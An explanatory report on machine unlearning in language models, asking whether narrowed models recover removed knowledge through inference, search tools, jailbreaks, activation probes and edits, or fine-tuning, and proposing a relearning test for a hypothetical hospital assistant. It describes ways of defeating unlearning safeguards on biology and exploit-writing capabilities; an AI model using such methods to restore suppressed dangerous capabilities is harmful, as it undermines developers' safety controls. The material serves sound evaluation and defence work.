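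Wang and colleagues conclude that models can reliably infer facts after ordinary unlearning, but they did not ask the unlearned models to infer the target facts. Their score only measures whether the models retain the supporting facts. They also chose the 100 targets with the most supporting chains, about 30 each. Many facts have far fewer, and a random phone number has none. The approach also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, DUMIC's average score across the five methods fell from 0.92 with 100 targets to 0.73 with 200.

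Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested unlearned models with multi-step questions. If a model was supposed to forget that someone was a French citizen, they might ask which continent his country was on. The unlearning method NPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 72% on direct questions, but by only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. Indirect questions did not always reveal more. RMU, which scrambles activations, lowered accuracy by 22% on direct questions and by 81% on questions that required ruling out alternatives.

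These questions mostly test for suppression. A model that names the right continent may still store the person's French citizenship in its weights, although "Europe" is also easier to guess than "France". *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that removed information can also appear in the written reasoning of models that handle both images and text.

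For the hospital, the assistant's ability to infer removed knowledge is probably a bigger problem in virology than in exploit code, because preventing it would mean removing medical facts the assistant needs.

### Looking it up

An assistant with a search tool can look up a missing fact instead of inferring it. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used NPO to make small Qwen models forget facts about either famous people or the Harry Potter books. They then connected the models to tools such as web search. Higher scores mean the answers contained more of the unwanted facts.

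| Model and subject | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Original with tools | Unlearned with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, famous people | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, Harry Potter | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Harry Potter | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

In two of the three cases, the unlearned model with tools revealed more than the original model did without them. Unlearning also generally made the models use tools more often on questions about the forgotten subjects.

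The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the unlearned models for declining these questions and penalise them for searching for the answers. With tools still connected, the scores in the last column fell to 47.5, 15.8 and 22.4. This is suppression, because the model learns not to look for or repeat information it could still find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training may not carry over to unfamiliar tools, and suggest also restricting the tools themselves.

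A model doesn't need a large collection of text to benefit from retrieval. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights and let them search collections of web text. A collection with one token per weight, or about 4 GB of text for a one-billion-weight model, typically provided 91% of the largest improvement they saw. Retrieval also helped when the collection contained only text from the model's own training data, giving 72–92% of the benefit of new text. Retrieval can therefore help a model use knowledge from its training, which may include knowledge that a developer has suppressed but not removed.

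Some developers now design models around retrieval. *Search From the Start* (2026) describes a model that learns to write search queries during pretraining, to make up for the limits on what it can store. A cap on the number of weights would be a poor guide to which facts such a model could use. Limited-memory language models go further and keep facts in an external store, where a developer can delete them. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) examines whether these models also retain some of the facts in their weights.

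Small models do not always use the information they retrieve. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave models passages containing the answers to questions they had got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B then answered 14.6% of these questions correctly. On questions it had got right without a passage, adding one reduced its accuracy from 100% to 58.4%. A badly designed search tool could therefore make a hospital's AI assistant worse at answering medical questions.

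These figures probably understate what small models can do. Pandey required an exact match, and accepting partial or wordy answers would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. The experiment also chose passages because they contained the answer's words, so some may not have answered the question. Compressing the Qwen models' weights to 4 bits may have lowered their scores too, although an uncompressed Llama model also did worse with ordinary retrieval than without it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were about the same size and did much better, so a firm shouldn't rely on a small model being bad at using the text it is given.

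### Missing facts and missing skills

The experiments above mostly restored facts. Context should be less effective at restoring skills, such as diagnosing an illness or writing a program, because a skill requires the model to choose and carry out many steps that no document spells out for the particular case.

Indirect evidence suggests that narrowed models could regain some capabilities through retrieval. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) reports that access to scientific literature raised Gemma 4's score on 250 fusion physics questions from 34.7 to between 48.5 and 49.4. It still trailed the four best models, and the stronger GPT-5.4 gained much less from the same access. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval could approach larger ones when answering from cited papers, but size still mattered for reasoning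 quality. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more in smaller models but improved multiple-choice accuracy more in larger ones. It seems easier to supply a model with relevant information than with the ability to use it.

None of these studies removed a skill and then tried to teach it through the prompt. Whether such teaching would work probably depends on which component skills remain. In the parity experiment, networks that could do the simple subtasks learned the composite task far more easily. Similarly, an assistant that can already program may need only a description of a security flaw, while one that was never trained on code would also have to learn programming from the prompt.

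In-context learning is a general skill that some narrow systems lack. Mini-Enedina, the beam-analysis model, produces nonsense when asked about other subjects, so a chemistry textbook in its prompt wouldn't help it answer chemistry questions. The hospital can't rely on this limitation, because its assistant has to interpret unfamiliar notes and guidelines.

Tools can also replace a missing skill. A model that can't multiply large numbers can send them to a calculator. If it can run code, it can make up for a low success rate by doing the repeated testing itself. If it can call a general model, it only has to pass on the request and return the answer, so its limit becomes what the general model can and will do. This is a simple example of Drexler's warning that individually safe specialists may form an unsafe system.

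### What the hospital's bound must name

The contract therefore has to describe the whole system. If K is the set of connections the assistant may use, the any-prompt bound becomes

s(θ, p, K) ≤ ε, for every permitted prompt p and every permitted set of connections K

The hospital would need to specify at least these:

| Input or connection | What it could restore | Possible term in the contract |
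|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | Facts, examples, whole guides | Who may upload files, and how long they may be |
| Medical literature search | Facts about dangerous biology | Which collections each group of staff may search |
| Open web search | Almost any published fact | Switched off |
| Code execution | Calculation and repeated testing | A fixed list of medical calculators |
| Other models | Anything those models can do | None, or named versions under the same bound |
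| Memory, caches and logs | Material from earlier sessions | What the system keeps, and for how long |

Deleting a document from a search index may leave copies elsewhere. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists logs, summaries, caches and queues of future training data among the places a developer would have to check.

Literature search is the hardest connection to restrict. Doctors need it, but it can return the same kind of abstracts that restored the missing answers in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The researchers suggest that developers who host a model could use this effect to control access, by letting only trusted users search collections with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The hospital could similarly give its infectious-disease specialists a virology collection that the general assistant can't search.

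The hospital's own technicians could invalidate the bound by adding one connection, so the contract should require new tests whenever the list changes. These restrictions protect only the hospital's installation, because an intruder who copies the weights can connect them to anything.

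## Testing what a narrowed model can still do

The hospital's contract now requires new tests whenever the assistant's connections change, so someone has to choose them. A tester can ask the model ordinary questions, ask them in unusual ways, examine its internal activations, or train it further. A positive result, meaning the test found the unwanted capability, is usually fairly easy to interpret, but the meaning of a negative result depends on what the tester tried.

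### Benchmarks outside the domain

The simplest test is to ask the narrowed model standard questions on subjects it should have lost. A high score shows that the model still has the capability and that ordinary users can access it. If staff ask similar questions in practice, a low score supports the ordinary-use bound, but it doesn't support any stronger claim.

Even this limited conclusion can depend on the format of the questions. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich had measured what they called "familiarity" by having the model continue a passage about the characters and having GPT-4 judge whether it had added details from the books. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

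Lynch and colleagues then gave both models trivia questions from a set of 1,239. The gap shrank greatly when the models chose between two answers, and the unlearned model did better than the original when they had to write a short answer. The researchers suspect that the familiarity score overstated how well the unlearning method worked. The method had trained the model to avoid the books' distinctive vocabulary, which a model doesn't need in order to choose "A" or "B".

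A firm could make the same mistake by testing its assistant only on text that resembles its forget set. Using only multiple-choice questions is also risky. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that such questions can miss damage to abilities the model should have kept, and that they do not fully evaluate methods that teach a model to reject questions. It recommends adding questions that the model must answer in its own words.

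Tests should also cover subjects close to the unwanted one. The Harry Potter model lost some knowledge of English mythology and the making of the films. A medical assistant could similarly lose useful knowledge of virology along with the dangerous kind, and a broad exam might not reveal the loss.

### Varied prompting

A stronger test is to prompt for the same capability in many ways. Lynch and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish and Russian, added summaries of the books, and tried two jailbreaks. In one, the user explained that a grandmother used to read the books aloud and asked for help remembering them. The jailbreaks and summaries modestly raised the unlearned model's familiarity score. The translations did not raise it, but the original model also did poorly in those languages, so that result is little evidence about whether the unlearning worked.

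*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found much larger effects from simple changes to the prompt, which raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. This is a relative increase, such as a rise from 2% to 37%.

If a tester finds a prompt that elicits a capability the narrowing was meant to block, the claim that no prompt can elicit it is false. The result also shows that the capability is still in the weights, unless the prompt itself supplied it. If the tester finds no such prompt, the result covers only the prompts tried. For example, the unlearning method RMU had withstood many automated attacks before people found working jailbreaks by hand.

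*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each model by its highest accuracy across a varied set of jailbreaks. This suits a bound that must hold for every prompt, but the highest of many scores can be high by luck. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 four-option questions. Its expected score is 25%, but if it guesses again under each of 20 prompts, its best score will average about 33%. A tester should therefore retest the most successful prompt on new questions.

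### Probes on activations

A model may hold information that never appears in its answers. To look for it, a tester can train a probe on the model's internal activations. For a question with two possible answers, a simple probe calculates

p(first answer is correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and training sets the weights w and the number b. The tester trains the probe on some questions and tests it on others. The language model itself does not change.

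Lynch and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the original and unlearned Harry Potter models. On easy questions, the probes were equally accurate for both models, and often more accurate than the original model's answers. On hard questions, the probes were slightly less accurate for the unlearned model. The unlearning therefore left much of the information in the activations.

A positive probe result needs a comparison, because a probe can learn something from almost any network. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) trained a small BERT network to sort news stories into four categories, then made it unlearn the difference between world news and business news. They scored each probe by its improvement over guessing, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. They also retrained each network and counted the updates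 it needed to tell the two categories apart again.

| Network | Probe score | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taught the two categories | 0.457 | 0 |
| Taught, then unlearned | 0.115 | 252 |
| Pretrained, never taught them | not given | 75 |
| Random weights | 0.140 | more than 1,000 |

The probe scored 0.140 on a random network that had learned nothing, presumably because different words still produce different activations. The unlearned network scored no higher, but it learned the categories at least four times faster than the random one, so the probe could not show how readily each network would learn. The unlearned network's speed did not necessarily come from leftover knowledge of the categories, since the network that was never taught them learned even faster.

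Probes can also miss knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes find little in models treated with RMU, although jailbreaks can still bring out the knowledge. RMU disrupts the activations that a probe reads, but the weights may still hold the facts. This weakens the evidence from Li and colleagues, who used probes to look for knowledge that RMU might have hidden.

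Editing a model's activations can reveal more than reading them. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues edited an unlearned model's activations in 2024, without changing its weights, and raised its score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They concluded that unlearning methods were no more robust than ordinary safety training, since both mostly hid knowledge.

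### Relearning and fresh teaching

Relearning is the strongest of these tests. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the Harry Potter model on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about 1% or 10% of the series. After 8,000 sentences, its familiarity score was close to the original model's before any fine-tuning.

It is hard to tell how much of this was recovery, because training on sentences from the books also teaches a model about the books. One solution is to run the same training on an oracle model for comparison. Deeb and Roger avoided the need for an oracle by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

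Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, nobody should be able to work out from the weights which year is correct. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the retraining test looks for signs that it isn't zero.

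In each experiment, the researchers used 785 facts, chosen so that knowing some would not help in guessing the rest. One set contained the years in which twentieth-century events happened. The researchers applied unlearning to all 785 facts, retrained the model on 628, and tested it on the other 157. The model should still fail on the 157 if unlearning had removed the facts, but it could answer them again if unlearning had only trained it not to state such facts, because retraining on the 628 could reverse that training.

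They measured the result as

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the 157 test facts. They tried six learning rates and kept the one that worked best. In Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining, with all three unlearning methods they tried. These were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the historical events, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge after RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep to 25%.

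The fourth set of facts consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. Complete removal would produce a similar rate, because even a model that guesses gets some answers right. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining.

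*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a blog post by Roger, explains that the test appeared to recover unlearned facts in an early version of this experiment, in which some names had two different birthdays. After the researchers corrected the data, the test no longer did so. The test can therefore come out negative, but a flaw in the data can make it look positive.

Facts taught by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing removal methods on pretrained knowledge, since a method that succeeds on newly taught facts may fail on the knowledge developers want to remove.

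They also checked whether the test could find knowledge they had hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the first half must still have contained the facts. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays had dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

A negative result still doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another. Skills can't be divided this way, because learning to write half of a set of exploits would help a model write the other half. The hospital's firm could use this test for facts about known flaws in particular software, but it would need an oracle comparison for the skill of writing exploits.

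### How the tester's choices change the result

Relearning tests can give very different results for the same model. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned models on the material to keep, the material to forget, or both. All of the material was about invented authors. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B. A higher score means the model reproduces more of what it should have forgotten.

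| Model | Before retraining | After material to keep | After material to forget | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |

RMU appears to resist relearning better than NPO when a tester uses only the forgotten material, but worse when the tester uses both kinds of material. The oracle's score hardly rose in any of the tests, so RMU's high score came mostly from knowledge the model already had.

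Part of the explanation may be that training changes a weight only if the data activates its input, so text about wanted subjects would have little effect on weights that respond only to unwanted ones. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* also found that the effect of retraining depends on the data. Unlearning methods that work on a model's outputs, such as NPO, were generally better at resisting retraining on the forgotten subject, while methods that disturb its activations were better at resisting retraining on other subjects.

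Training on harmless data can give the clearest evidence that a capability was suppressed, as the 400 everyday instructions did for Exclusive Unlearning. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues (2025) on this "benign relearning", in which ordinary training material revives supposedly forgotten knowledge. If training on harmless data doesn't restore a capability, training on more relevant data still might.

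Learning rates matter just as much. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten existing defences at up to five learning rates each. Nine were applied to a finished model, and the tenth was the pretraining filter from *Deep Ignorance*. Each of the ten models reached the target of 60% on WMDP's biology questions at one or more of the learning rates.

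One of the defences, TAR, was designed to withstand tampering. At the lowest learning rate, the model scored only 31% after 510 training steps, but at five times that rate it reached 61% after about 126. A tester who had tried only the lowest rate would have reported that the defence was strong.

These results don't show how much knowledge each defence had removed. An ordinary Llama model scored only 48% before the attack, so reaching 60% required new learning as well as any recovery. The distinction matters little to an attacker, but a tester who wants to measure recovery should set the target no higher than the general model's original score.

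Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that made training fail at every learning rate they tried. They proved that a knowledgeable attacker could still undo it, though this would make the model larger. A defence that survives a sweep of learning rates may therefore still fail against a different kind of attack.

Testing models at a single retraining setting can still help rank them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every model on 50 forgotten documents at one learning rate and claims only to compare them at that budget. Chen and colleagues screen models with even less computation, using a score that predicts relearning from which weights the unlearning changed. Across 30 models, the score's rank correlation with the rise in forgotten material after retraining was −0.78. The score can't replace the retraining test, but it could help a firm choose which models to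 test first.

Retraining tests may also give some warning about prompts that nobody has tried. Che and colleagues (2025) argue for attacks that tamper with the model in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Since the retraining-cost bound implies the any-prompt bound, thorough retraining attacks that recover little suggest that untried prompts will recover little too. This estimates the limit but doesn't guarantee it, because a badly chosen training run can recover less than a good prompt.

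### A relearning test for the hospital

Taken together, these studies suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose a target score in advance, on test tasks that will not appear in the training data. To measure recovery, set the target no higher than the general model's score.
2. Prepare several kinds of training data, including everyday text, text from the retained domain, examples of the unwanted skill, and mixtures of these.
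3. For each kind of data, try learning rates from too low to have much effect to high enough to damage the model. Vary the other training settings too, and test the model at intervals.
4. Stop every run at the same limit on examples and computing time, and record the runs that fail.
5. Repeat the whole search on an oracle model, or on the closest available substitute.
6. For each model, report the lowest cost that reached the target, along with the number of settings tried.

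Frequent testing is important because too much training can lower the score again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which uses Deeb and Roger's test, therefore smooths the accuracy curve and reports its highest point.

The recovery cost from such a search is

Ĉ(θ) = the smallest C(θ, a) among the settings a that the tester tried

where C(θ, a) is the cost of reaching the target from weights θ with setting a. A better attack might cost less, so Ĉ can only overstate the true minimum. The ratio r depends on two such searches, so it can be wrong in either direction. A careless search on the narrowed model makes r too high, and a careless search on the oracle makes it too low.

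Suppose the firm tests whether the hospital's assistant can relearn to write exploits (all the figures in this example are invented). It sets the target at 20 solved exercises out of 200, a level the general model easily reached. The contract limits the test to 5,000 examples of exploit code and 100 hours on one graphics processor. The firm can't afford to build an oracle, so it borrows a model of the same size whose developer filtered exploit code out of the pretraining data. The table shows how many examples of exploit code each model needed.

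| Training data | Learning rate | Assistant | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code only | Low | not reached | not reached |
| Exploit code only | Medium | 3,200 | 4,500 |
| Exploit code only | High | 2,400 | not reached |
| Exploit and ordinary code | Low | 4,800 | not reached |
| Exploit and ordinary code | Medium | 900 | 3,600 |
| Exploit and ordinary code | High | 1,500 | 4,000 |

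If the firm had run only the first setting, it could have reported that the assistant withstood 5,000 examples. With only the second setting, it would have found r = 3,200 ÷ 4,500 = 0.71, which looks close to removal. The full search gives r = 900 ÷ 3,600 = 0.25.

The assistant has failed the retraining-cost bound, since it reached a success rate of 10% within the budget and the contract allows less than one in 300. If no run had reached the target, the firm could have said only that these six settings failed to reach it. That would not have been enough to pass the contract, because a model can exceed one success in 300 long before it solves 20 exercises in 200. With the results in the table, the firm could write:

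In a search of six settings, the assistant solved at least 20 of 200 unseen exercises after training on 900 examples of exploit code. The comparison model needed 3,600 examples to reach that threshold.

### Recovery time without stored information

In the paper that included the probe comparison, Rosati and colleagues argue that the absence of information from a model's weights does not guarantee slow relearning. Such a guarantee would make certification much easier, because a firm could show that the weights hold nothing about exploits and skip the search for attacks.

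They define recovery time as the number of training updates an attack needs to bring the loss on the unwanted task down to a chosen level ε:

τ(θ, A) = the smallest t for which the expected loss after t updates is at most ε

Here θ is the released model and A is an attack, which includes the optimiser, the learning rate and the choice of weights to train. If a certificate has to cover a whole family of attacks, it must hold for the fastest one. A certificate based on information would therefore need a function B such that

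B(information in the released model) ≤ τ(θ, A), for every model and attack covered

The difficulty is that information describes the model at release, while recovery time depends on how the model changes during training. A tiny model from the paper shows the difference. Its input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and its output is a × b × x. The loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

Consider two versions of the model, one with a = 0 and b = 1, and the other with a = 0 and b = 0. Both always output 0, so neither output reveals anything about the correct answer. One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the first version to a = 1 and b = 1, which answers perfectly. In the second version, the slope of the loss is zero for both weights, so the same training never changes anything. (An attacker could still get it moving by altering the weights directly.)

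Neither version contains any information about the answer, but one recovers in a single step. A certificate based on information alone would have to give both versions the same bound, so it could never guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

Filtering the training data does not avoid the problem. A model that never saw a set of exploits can't hold information about those files, but its general programming ability can still let it learn them quickly. A model can also keep information about an example that barely helps it relearn that example. In another of the paper's constructions, a model sees one unwanted example early in training, and each later update shrinks its effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, the example changes a weight by 0.1, and after 50 more updates that change has shrunk to about 0.0005. The sign of the weight still reveals the example's label exactly, but the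 model starts relearning from almost the same loss as one that never saw the example.

This argument limits what anyone can prove from information alone, but it does not show that filtering or unlearning fails in practice. To test this, the researchers used the published models from *Deep Ignorance*. They found that the filtered model's advantage in resisting retraining could disappear after an easy change that left its outputs the same.

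They suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to tampering, which goes further than their evidence. The experiment used one pair of models, with three runs per condition and 293 updates per run, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered model caught up on the questions used for training, but on 100 questions held back for testing it scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. That gap could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the filtered model had fully caught up. The researchers also never tried to speed up the unfiltered model in the same way, which might have restored its lead.

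The small news-sorting network shows how this could affect the ratio r. In one run, the unlearned network needed 280 updates to recover, but only 25 after a similar change that preserved its outputs. The pretrained network that had never learned the two categories needed 75 updates on average, so using it as the oracle would give an r of 3.7 before the change and 0.33 after it. The unlearned network would seem harder to teach than an untaught one before the change, but would seem to have only suppressed the skill afterward. Here too, the researchers did not speed up the comparison network, so 0.33 may be too low.

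Guaranteeing that recovery is slow would require an upper limit on the progress each permitted attack can make at every stage of training. Rosati and colleagues do not have such a limit. Their formula for recovery time gives a number of updates that is enough for an attack to succeed under certain conditions, not the minimum that any permitted attack would need.
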